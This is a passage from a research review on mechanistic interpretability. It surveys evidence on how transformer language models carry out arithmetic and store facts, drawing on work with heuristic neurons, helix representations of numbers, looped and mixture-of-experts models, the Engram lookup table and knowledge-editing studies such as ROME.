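Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a large collection of simple rules, none of which is enough on its own. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, focusing on Llama 3 8B, and used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" covering all four basic operations.

When a model does arithmetic, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers do most of the remaining computation. In Llama 3 8B, a linear classifier could read the answer at the last position from layer 16 onwards. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of these later layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on each operation. About 45 per cent of the neurons that were important for one operation were not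 important for any other.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" describes the MLP neurons used in arithmetic as key-value memories, following Geva and colleagues. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to one of the two numbers in the problem, for example when it is even, and often pass information to later layers instead of raising an answer's score. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of "158" slightly, and together they make it the top answer.

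An automated method matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. A neuron counted as a match if the prompts that most activated it overlapped enough with those the heuristic should cover. The researchers had chosen the types by looking at the neurons' activity, which partly explains the high figure.

Two ablation experiments provide better evidence. In the first, setting all the neurons of one heuristic to zero lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers, which started at 95 per cent, by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other prompts usually fell less. In the second, Nikankin and colleagues used a prompt's numbers and result to predict which heuristics it needed, then removed neurons belonging to those heuristics. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested. Removing the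 same number of randomly chosen important neurons did much less damage.

The account also helps explain why Llama 3 8B fails in a way that an exact algorithm would not. Prompts that the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, but their total contribution to the right answer was smaller.

### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more orderly method, which they call the Clock algorithm. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 6.9B got 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 per cent.

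In their account, the residual stream represents a number a by its size and by its position on several circles:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

The periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair works like the hand of a clock that goes round once every T numbers. A matrix C turns these nine values into a vector in the stream, h(a) = C · B(a)ᵀ. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix because it combines circular and linear movement.

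A model can add two numbers by adding their angles. For 36 + 59, two of the circles give:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | The answer ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The answer is 95 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the larger circle, compared with 36° on the smaller one, so the smaller circle is a more reliable guide to the last digit. The larger circle alone would be enough if the model could read angles exactly. The two circles complement each other much as the rough and exact paths do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

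Kantamneni and Tegmark first tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. They patched activations from one sum into another, using a fitted helix in place of the real activation at the first number. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by only 3.09. The helix therefore contains most of the information about the number that GPT-J needs for addition.

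The researchers then traced how GPT-J's 28 layers use these helices. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that into an answer. The selected neurons, about 1 per cent of the model's neurons, were enough to complete 80 per cent of the prompts correctly. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves of the four periods, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

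The step that combines the helices remains unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the model uses identities such as:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

The Clock algorithm requires multiplying information about one number by information about the other. An attention head with a fixed attention pattern could bring the two numbers' helices together but not multiply them. MLP neurons are nonlinear and could approximate the products, but the researchers could not isolate this computation. They acknowledge that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods a model uses. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

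### Whether both accounts can hold

The two accounts overlap considerably. A wave with a period of 2 in the first number separates even numbers from odd ones, which is one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics. A wave with a period of 100 is high over a range of numbers, so it could produce a range heuristic. The same neuron could therefore be part of a bag of heuristics and also read from a helix.

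Each account also helps explain something that the other doesn't. Nikankin and colleagues show which inputs activate the neurons, but not how a neuron comes to respond to a certain range of results. A helix representing the sum would give the neurons a suitable input. A large set of imperfect neurons would explain why GPT-J gets almost a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, which would be surprising if it carried out the Clock algorithm exactly.

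They still disagree about how unified the procedure is. Nikankin and colleagues think waves are only part of a more complex mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark place one representation of the sum at the centre of the computation. Researchers could test this directly by changing the sum in that representation and checking whether all the heuristic neurons respond to the new sum.

Models most likely add by forming an approximate representation of the sum and using many neurons to translate parts of it into an answer. The evidence for this is weaker for other operations. The helix captured less of the relevant information than the statistical summary did for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the heuristics for those tasks may depend on something else.

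### Sharing components between tasks

A feature that helps Claude add 36 and 59 also helps it work out the year a journal volume was published. This reuse suggests that a component performs an operation and does not just store the answer to one question.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, measured how many attention heads GPT-2 medium reuses across two tasks. The first was the choice between two names that Wang and colleagues had studied. In the second, the prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78 per cent) were the same in both tasks. The main difference was that the name task used inhibition heads, which turn the name movers away from the wrong name, while the colour task used heads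 that gather information from the question.

GPT-2 medium always chose one of the three colours but was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. Merullo and colleagues suspected that it lacked a useful signal from the inhibition heads, so they forced three of these heads, and one negative name mover, to read from the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent without any new errors.

The intervention gave the model information about the answer, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so the gain in accuracy is less interesting than how it came about. When they changed only the three inhibition heads, accuracy was 81.5 per cent, and the name movers attended less to the wrong colours, as the circuit for names predicts. These later heads therefore responded to the same signal in a different task.

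The result has limited bearing on MLP layers because both tasks require copying from the prompt, and Merullo and colleagues patched only attention heads, letting the MLP layers' outputs change in response. They also note that in GPT-2 small, the greater-than circuit shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the circuit for names. Different procedures can therefore use quite different components in the same model, and the one that compares numbers depends most on MLP layers.

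### Small sets of neurons

The most precise recent evidence comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They looked for the MLP neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. For instance, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". Agreement is a procedure by this report's definition because it applies to any noun, including one the model has never seen as a subject.

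About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on two tests. In the first test, replacing all the other MLP neurons with their average activations preserved the model's preference for the right verb. In the second, replacing only these neurons removed that preference. Both tests left the attention heads intact, so the neurons may depend on heads to bring information from the subject to the verb. The sentences followed four fixed patterns, with 40 test pairs for each.

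Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from dimensions of the MLP output had to be about 100 times as large as circuits built from neurons. The earlier comparison between arithmetic and facts also used output dimensions, so repeating it with neurons could show more clearly whether the two tasks overlap.

They also studied a task that combines facts with a procedure. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had found features for both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and also a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the features for Dallas made it name other state capitals, and suppressing those for naming a capital made it give answers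 that were not capitals.

In an instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the answer by adjusting them. These neurons fit the familiar view of MLP layers as a store of facts, since the link between Dallas and Texas is a fact. But using the result of one lookup as the input to another is a procedure, which would work as well for other cities. In this task, MLP layers both supply the facts and help carry out the steps that combine them.

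### Stored sums

Defenders of the modular view can reply that MLP arithmetic is a form of recall. Nikankin and colleagues call the neurons they studied memorised heuristics, and Lindsey and colleagues describe features that work like entries in a lookup table. If a model has stored the answers to common sums, it retrieves them as it retrieves the names of capital cities, without carrying out a procedure.

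A large language model could store the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 using a tiny fraction of its parameters. There are 10,000 ordered pairs, and their sums have 199 possible values, so a complete table needs about 76,000 bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, the table would take fewer than 40,000 parameters, in a model that has billions.

The experiments are evidence against a table of whole sums, in which each entry would cover one pair of numbers. The neurons that researchers found respond instead to ranges, remainders and last digits, and removing them impairs whole classes of sums. The entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9 covers 200 of the 10,000 ordered pairs, and the model can also use it for dates and measurements. When researchers replaced it with the entry for two numbers ending in 9, only the last digit of the year changed, as one would expect if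 the model assembles its answer from parts.

The reply is more convincing for those parts. The model may well have memorised that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, as children memorise one-digit sums. But a child who uses those sums to add 36 and 59 is still carrying out a procedure, and the model likewise has to select the right entries and combine them with an estimate of the total. MLP layers do much of this selecting and combining, after attention has brought the numbers together. Even if every stored entry counts as a fact, the modular view is wrong to place the rest of the addition in attention alone.

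Researchers don't yet know how general the procedure is. The studies of GPT-J, Pythia and Llama mostly tested sums of small numbers that each fit into one token, and many of these sums probably occur in training text. Dong and colleagues' MixiT network cannot have relied on stored sums when it added ten-digit numbers, because there are about 10²⁰ pairs of them. But that network learned only addition, and models that split numbers into single digits may use different methods than models that treat 36 as one token.

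## The view that facts need parameters and reasoning needs depth

MLP layers help with arithmetic as well as facts, and attention weights can hold facts too, so the type of module may be the wrong way to separate facts from procedures. Some researchers instead separate them by the resources they need. On this view, the number of facts a model can store depends on its number of parameters, while how well it reasons in several steps depends on its depth, the number of layers it can apply one after another.

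### Why the resources might differ

Each parameter can hold only a limited number of bits, so storing more independent facts takes more parameters, as with the hand-built MLP layers. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) uses this limit to prove a minimum size for transformers that memorise arbitrary examples. Running the same weights a second time adds no parameters, so it doesn't let the model store more facts.

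A procedure can be much shorter than the list of cases it covers, but it may take many steps in a fixed order. Given "a = 1, b = a, c = b, d = c", a model that follows the assignments one by one has to find c before d. Each layer can only use what earlier layers have computed, so the number of layers limits how many steps fit in one pass. Models can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results, since each new token allows another pass. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, compare this to running a model in a loop.

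The order of layers also matters when the steps are lookups. If a model goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin in one pass, the layer that supplies "Austin" has to come after the one that supplies "Texas". The model could not use a link between Texas and Austin for this question if the link existed only in an earlier layer.

### Running the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer sends the residual stream through the same layers several times. One layer looped 12 times takes as many sequential steps as 12 separate layers but has a twelfth of their parameters. Researchers can therefore change a model's depth without changing how much it can store.

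Saunshi and colleagues first trained small models on three procedural tasks. One was to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers. Another was to find the previous occurrence of the last letter in a sequence, take the letter after it, and repeat the search from there for up to 32 hops. The third was to solve artificial arithmetic problems in which quantities depended on one another.

| Task | Separate layers | One layer, run once | One layer, looped |
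|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 100.0% (12 layers) | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 times) |
| Following 32 hops | 99.6% (6 layers) | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 times) |
| Arithmetic problems | 73.2% (8 layers) | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 times) |

These procedures need depth more than parameters. But the tasks require hardly any stored facts, so they test only the claim that reasoning needs depth.

To test both halves of this view, Saunshi and colleagues trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The largest had 24 separate layers and a billion parameters. The others had fewer layers and ran them either once or enough times to reach a depth of 24. One variant had 12 layers' worth of parameters but looped only the middle layers.

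| Model | Facts, no source given | Questions about a given text | Maths word problems | Variable assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 11.2% | 33.9% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers, once | 8.2% | 26.9% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12 layers, twice | 9.3% | 30.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 12 layers, middle looped | 11.0% | 32.3% | 28.3% | 56.5% |
| 4 layers, once | 1.8% | 13.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| 4 layers, six times | 6.7% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

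They measured how much of the advantage of 24 separate layers a looped model recovered:

gap closed = (looped − shallow) / (deep − shallow)

Looping 12 layers twice closed 37 per cent of the gap on facts, 56 per cent on questions about a given text and 282 per cent on maths problems. The maths figure looks more dramatic than it is because the original gap was only 2.6 percentage points. The variable-assignment scores are the most persuasive, since every looped model beat the one with 24 separate layers.

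The results for facts fit the view less well. Looping four layers six times raised factual accuracy from 1.8 to 6.7 per cent without adding parameters, so recall also benefits from depth. This makes sense if a model needs several steps to assemble a name and select the right attribute. The variant with a looped middle is harder to reconcile with the view, because it closed 94 per cent of the gap on facts but only 62 per cent on maths, and the view predicts the reverse.

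Saunshi and colleagues also trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that made each block of four layers resemble the next. The blocks' weights became almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 (1 means identical directions). Accuracy rose from 29.3 to 36.4 per cent on maths and from 11.2 to 12.5 per cent on facts. So a model can come close to repeating one computation without losing facts, perhaps because it stores them in the small differences between blocks.

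### Measuring what looping adds

Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested storage more directly in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). Following Allen-Zhu and Li's method, they trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters on biographies of up to 500,000 invented people. Models that ran their layers four times stored about 2 bits per parameter, the same as models that ran them once. This is the clearest evidence that storage depends on the number of parameters.

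To test procedures, Zhu and colleagues used nested sums and products modulo 23, and the model had to give the result without writing down any steps. On expressions with 24 operations, three layers scored 11.0 per cent when run once and 92.2 per cent when run four times. Twelve separate layers scored 34.8 per cent. Depth alone can't explain why the three repeated layers did better than the twelve separate ones, since both models had a depth of 12. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing weights makes a repeated procedure easier to learn, because there are fewer possible solutions to search during training. The advantage did not appear in every model with repeated layers, since six layers run twice scored only 35.1 per cent.

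Looped models also needed fewer training examples to answer questions that chain three facts, such as who is the teacher of the instructor of someone's colleague, possibly because each loop makes every stored fact available again for the next step. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, the number of loops needed grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. Each loop joins paths that the model has already found, so the model can cover two links, then four, then eight. But the proof requires a residual stream twice as wide as the number of items. The proof also assumes that every position can read from every other, which language models don't allow.

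The same team trained larger looped models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens with up to four loops. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the 1.4-billion-parameter version scored 41.2 per cent after one loop and 67.5 per cent after four. Its score fell to 64.5 per cent after eight loops, more than it was trained with, so extra depth is useful only if the model has learned to use it.

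### Adding experts without adding steps

Mixture-of-experts models allow the opposite experiment, because additional experts give a model more parameters but no more layers.

Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer models to memorise phone books with up to 3 million invented entries, and recorded the largest book each could recall with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Mixture-of-experts models did as well as standard models with the same total number of parameters, even when they used only 2 of 64 experts per token. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a standard model with ten times as many.

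The same models gained little from additional experts at finding the shortest path in new graphs with 50 nodes. Accuracy on this task depended on the number of active parameters. The pattern was similar in 20-layer models trained on about 65 billion tokens of text. Accuracy on factual questions rose with the total number of parameters, but standard models did better on common sense and mathematics than mixture-of-experts models of the same total size.

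These results are good evidence for the claim about facts, but they don't show that reasoning needs depth. Within each experiment, all the models had the same number of layers, and the active parameters grew because the layers became wider. The accompanying theory is also about width. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a one-layer model below a certain width cannot reliably determine whether a graph contains a two-step path between two points, however many experts it has. The experiments separate the number of parameters a model stores from the amount of computation it does per token. The extra parameters were also all in MLP layers, so we would expect the same result if the familiar view that MLP layers store facts were right.

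### Estimating size from knowledge

If each fact takes up a fixed amount of space, we should be able to estimate a model's size from how many facts it stores. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Typical answers are the year a little-known institution opened, or a computer scientist's field and a piece of their work. Someone who knows only that the year lies between 1500 and 2025 needs about 9 more bits of information to specify it, and reasoning cannot supply them.

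Li, of Pine AI, tested 93 models whose sizes are public, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which explained 91 per cent of the variation in accuracy. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation and active parameters 41 per cent. Estimates for individual models are rough, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from about a third of the estimate to about three times it.

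Li compared models over time to test the idea that facts can't be compressed. Researchers have reported that the number of parameters needed to reach a given score on standard tests halves about every 3.5 months. If the same were true of obscure facts, accuracy on them should have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month for models of a given size. Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero.

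Li's selection of questions may make the relation with size look stronger than it is. Li excluded any question that a more capable reference model missed and a less capable one got right, which favoured questions on which larger models do better. The study also measures only factual knowledge, so its claim that procedures do compress relies on other researchers' results from standard tests, which mix reasoning with knowledge.

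### Early layers and late layers

A more specific claim is that early layers hold knowledge and reasoning happens in later layers. If so, facts and procedures would be in different places. But this claim does not follow from reasoning's need for depth, since a looped model uses the same layers at every stage.

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and measured the effect on performance. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday situation, removing early layers of the Llama model cut accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, while removing later ones had almost no effect. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of the Qwen model cut accuracy by more than 50 points. They conclude that knowledge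 is mainly in shallow layers and that reasoning depends heavily on deeper ones.

However, they scored these two tests differently. For HellaSwag, they compared the probabilities the model gave to possible endings. For GSM8K, the model had to write out a solution. In their own experiments on MMLU, only the first few layers seemed important when they compared the probabilities of the answers. When the same models had to write an answer to the same questions, removing middle and deep layers also caused large losses. In addition, a model that has to write many tokens has many more chances to make a mistake. The apparent contrast between shallow knowledge and deep reasoning could therefore come partly from the scoring.

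Studies also disagree about what a benchmark measures. Song and colleagues use HellaSwag to study knowledge, whereas Jelassi and colleagues count it as a reasoning test. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which compares 16 models on 24 benchmarks, instead places tasks on a continuum according to how much a model has to transform the information it recalls. Even within GSM8K, the important layers vary. In a later experiment by Song and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and a version trained on another model's reasoning depended most on shallow and middle layers, which contradicts a simple rule that reasoning depends on deep layers.

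*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about depth from a different kind of evidence. It compares a model's activations in fast and slow thinking modes, and reports that lower layers behave alike in both while higher layers diverge. It infers that lower layers retrieve knowledge and higher layers adjust the answer by reasoning. The inference is weak, because lower layers would also behave alike if they only processed the words of the question.

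Stolfo and colleagues measured facts and arithmetic in the same way in GPT-J, so their comparison is better evidence of a difference in depth, although arithmetic is only one kind of procedure.

### A lookup table for phrases

Some designers build the separation into the model. In January 2026, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, presented Engram, a memory table that the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University developed for mixture-of-experts models. At each position, the lookup works as follows:

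1. The model merges variants of the same token, such as "Apple" and "apple".
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three. If each word is one token, "Diana, Princess of Wales" ends in "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
3. Fixed formulas turn each of these two strings into eight row numbers. The model reads the 16 rows and joins them into one vector, e. Different strings may share a row, but they are unlikely to share all eight.
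4. The model compares e with the residual stream, h, to check whether the stored information fits the context:

   α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The model then slightly adjusts α · W_V e by mixing in nearby positions, and adds it to the stream.

The rows and the matrices W_K and W_V are learned, but the row numbers depend only on the text, whereas an MLP layer has to compare its input with all its keys. A computer can therefore work out the row numbers in advance and fetch the rows from cheaper memory while the model is running. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed processing by less than 3 per cent.

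Cheng and colleagues trained two 30-layer models on 262 billion tokens each and compared them. Both had 26.7 billion parameters, with 3.8 billion active for each token. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 72 selectable experts per layer. The other had 55 per layer, and the parameters saved went into a 5.7-billion-parameter table used at layers 2 and 15.

| Test | Experts only | With the table |
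|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about named entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| DROP (reasoning about a given text) | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| Finding several items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

Surprisingly, TriviaQA and PopQA, the purest tests of factual recall in this table, improved least. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the layers that the lookup saves. In an earlier experiment they cite, a model needed six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person. If a lookup table identifies common phrases at layer 2, more layers are left for reasoning.

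They support this by comparing the vectors inside the two models. Layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled about layer 12 of the model without it. They took these vectors from the last token of each name, so the comparison shows that the model with the table recognizes names in earlier layers, but not that it uses the layers it saves for reasoning.

The table could not replace the experts. Cheng and colleagues kept the total size constant and varied how they divided the inactive parameters between the experts and the table. The models predicted best with 20 to 25 per cent of these parameters in the table, and worse with much more or much less. This fits the view that a model needs both storage and computation, although the table stores frequent phrases of every kind, including "By the way", not just facts.

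### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues also disabled the table in a trained model. On factual tests, the model kept 29 to 44 per cent of its original performance, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the passage contains the information, it kept 81 to 93 per cent. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts.

The difference is large, but the experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion. The model always had the table during training, so its other layers never had to work without it. They may still store facts about Diana but fail to retrieve them when the table no longer helps identify her. The ordinary mixture-of-experts model, which was trained without a table, also did nearly as well on TriviaQA, so experts can store most of these facts when trained that way.

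The experiment also doesn't show that procedures survive. Cheng and colleagues focused on factual recall and reading comprehension because they expected noisy results on tasks that mix several abilities. To answer a question from a passage, a model has to do some selecting and copying, but this doesn't test whether it could still do arithmetic.

### The cost of writing facts into shared weights

*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) studies personal facts, such as the name of a user's doctor, in smaller models of this type. The study has the same author as the knowledge probes, so it isn't independent support for the view. It compares two ways of adding facts to a trained model. One changes only the table rows that the relevant phrase selects. The other is LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights to modify existing matrices, here those of the attention heads.

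Li wrote facts about 20 invented users into a model with 1.22 billion parameters, using either LoRA or table edits, and measured the loss on unrelated text. LoRA more than tripled the loss, while the table edits left it almost unchanged. The additional LoRA weights act on every token, but a table row has no effect unless the text contains a string that selects it.

LoRA harmed reasoning less consistently. Li tested reasoning with indirect questions, which require the model to use a stored fact rather than repeat it. In a base model, LoRA lowered accuracy on these questions by about 13 percentage points on average, and 85 per cent of users got worse results. In four models trained to follow instructions, it raised average accuracy by about 9 to 22 points, and at most 20 per cent of users got worse results. Li suggests that stronger models reason well enough to mask the disturbance.

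Combining the table with a separate reasoning LoRA shared by all users was 5.6 times as accurate on indirect questions as using individual LoRAs. Part of that advantage comes from the shared LoRA, which had learned to reason from many other users' facts. LoRA is also only one way of writing into shared weights. ROME edits a shared matrix too but did little harm to similar facts, so interference depends on how facts are written as well as on whether weights are shared.

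### A rule and its exceptions

English verbs usually form the past tense with "-ed", but "go" becomes "went". A model has to apply the rule to verbs it has never seen and memorise the exceptions. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026), Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mathematically study a single network that has to do both.

A small example, separate from their own analysis, shows when it can work. Suppose that a rule r(x) answers every question with +1 or −1, and that M exceptions need the opposite answer. A network could add a correction for each exception:

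f(x) = r(x) − 2 Σᵢ r(xᵢ) (φ(xᵢ) · φ(x))

The sum runs over the exceptions, and φ turns each input into a vector of length 1 with D entries. When x is one of the exceptions, its own term changes +1 to −1 or the reverse. When x is a new input, all the corrections should ideally cancel out. If the vectors point in random directions, each dot product is typically about 1/√D, so the corrections add up to an error of about:

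2 · √(M/D)

With D = 10,000 and 100 exceptions, the error is about 0.2, which is usually too small to change the rule's answer. With 10,000 exceptions, it is about 2, and the rule becomes unreliable. The network stores only the sum of all the corrections, which takes D adjustable numbers. It therefore needs more parameters to handle more exceptions, but not a longer rule. It also doesn't need a separate module, because the same D numbers hold every exception and affect the answer to every question.

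### Divisions that designers build in

The main objection to using these experiments as evidence about location is that ordinary transformers need not have the divisions that researchers can build. An Engram model has a table because its designers added one, and a looped model reuses its layers because its design allows nothing else. Dugan and colleagues got a transformer to store all its facts in one MLP layer only by closing off the alternatives. Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary models rebuild a lookup table in their early layers. Their improved scores suggest that doing so wastes some depth, but an ordinary model could still mix the lookup with other computations in the same neurons.

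Defenders of the resource view can reply that it doesn't depend on a built-in division. The limit on bits per parameter applies to every network, and ordinary models showed the expected relation between knowledge and size when probed. This is a good reply about storage, but the evidence that reasoning needs depth is strongest for small artificial tasks, and experiments on language models show that width and reusing weights matter too.

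The reply also gives up most of the claim about where facts are. Li writes a model's size as a sum:

N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling

The three terms are the parameters for facts, for procedures and for language. This may be useful as a parameter budget, but Li doesn't measure the terms separately, and in an ordinary transformer one weight could contribute to all three. The division might instead follow directions within the weights, but estimating how many parameters the facts require would not identify those directions.

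## Whether changing a component shows what it stores

Researchers usually try to locate a particular fact by changing part of a model and observing the effect on its answer, as Dai and colleagues did with neurons and Meng and colleagues did with an MLP matrix. The familiar view that MLP layers store facts relies on inferring that a layer stores a fact because changing the layer changes the answer, but this inference can be wrong.

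### Carriers, overrides and backups

The component may only pass information on, like the attention heads in Pythia 2.8B that carry an athlete's sport to the end of the prompt.

An edit may also override a fact that the model stores elsewhere. Suppose that the residual stream has only two numbers, the scores of "Seattle" and "Paris". When the model reads about the Space Needle, layer 5 adds (3, 0) and layer 9 adds nothing. A researcher then edits layer 9 so that it adds (0, 5):

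before: (3, 0) + (0, 0) = (3, 0)

after: (3, 0) + (0, 5) = (3, 5)

After the edit to layer 9, the model answers "Paris", but layer 5 is unchanged and the residual stream between the two layers still contains "Seattle". The edit shows that layer 9 can store a fact about the Space Needle, but it doesn't show that layer 9 stored the original one.

Backup components can cause the opposite mistake, as with the heads that copy names. If layers 5 and 9 both added (3, 0), removing either one alone would still leave "Seattle" with the highest score, so neither would seem to store the fact.

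### Editing layers that tracing does not pick out

If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where the fact is. Meng and colleagues had compared causal tracing with editing, but only using averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they calculated two numbers at each layer they edited:

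tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

edit success = (q_after − q_before) / (1 − q_before)

Here p is the probability of the true answer and q is the probability of the false answer the edit should produce. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some MLP outputs raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5. Hase and colleagues restored five layers at a time and used ROME to edit one layer at a time.

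Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and a related method normally edit. The edits still worked, with an average success of 99 per cent at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so facts that tracing located there were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. In most layers, the correlation was close to zero.

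| Used to predict the success of a ROME edit | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These percentages are limited evidence because ROME succeeded at almost every layer. That left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain, and the choice of layer probably mattered mostly because results were poor at the last one. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing barely helped in choosing a layer even for erasing a fact, where the fact's location should matter most.

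Hase and colleagues suggest that edits override facts, as in the Space Needle example. In their view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream.

The study removes one of the two pieces of evidence for Meng and colleagues' conclusion, because an edit that works almost anywhere cannot confirm that the fact was in the middle MLP layers. It does not show that causal tracing is wrong, and Hase and colleagues still consider tracing informative about which activations carry a fact. The experiments used only short English prompts and two models, the larger of which has 6 billion parameters.

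### Neurons for grammar

Dai and colleagues searched for neurons that affect a model's recall of facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They gave BERT 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", in which only one determiner agrees with the noun. One neuron in layer 10 scored high for both "this" and "that", and one in layer 9 scored high for both "these" and "those". Setting these neurons to zero changed the probabilities BERT gave to the determiners.

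The number of neurons is small partly because of the method, which uses the same adjustable threshold as Dai and colleagues' search. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 neurons to control a similar kind of agreement in a much larger model.

Grammatical agreement, as in "those horses", is a procedure. A search that finds neurons for it as readily as for the capital of Ireland therefore cannot show that those neurons specialise in facts. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They also report that suppressing the neurons often shifts the probabilities without changing the model's top answer, and that the patterns partly reflect how often words occur together.

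They also argue that edited models fail tests that someone who had learned the new fact would pass. A model that has learned that a dentist treats toothache should also accept that a dentist treats tooth pain. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should answer Canada when asked which country's capital is Rome. ROME edits failed both kinds of test. In an earlier study that Niu and colleagues cite, edits succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on reworded prompts but only about 50 per cent when the model had to draw a conclusion. For example, after an edit changed where the computer scientist Watts Humphrey studied from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should have said he studied in Boston, not Dublin.

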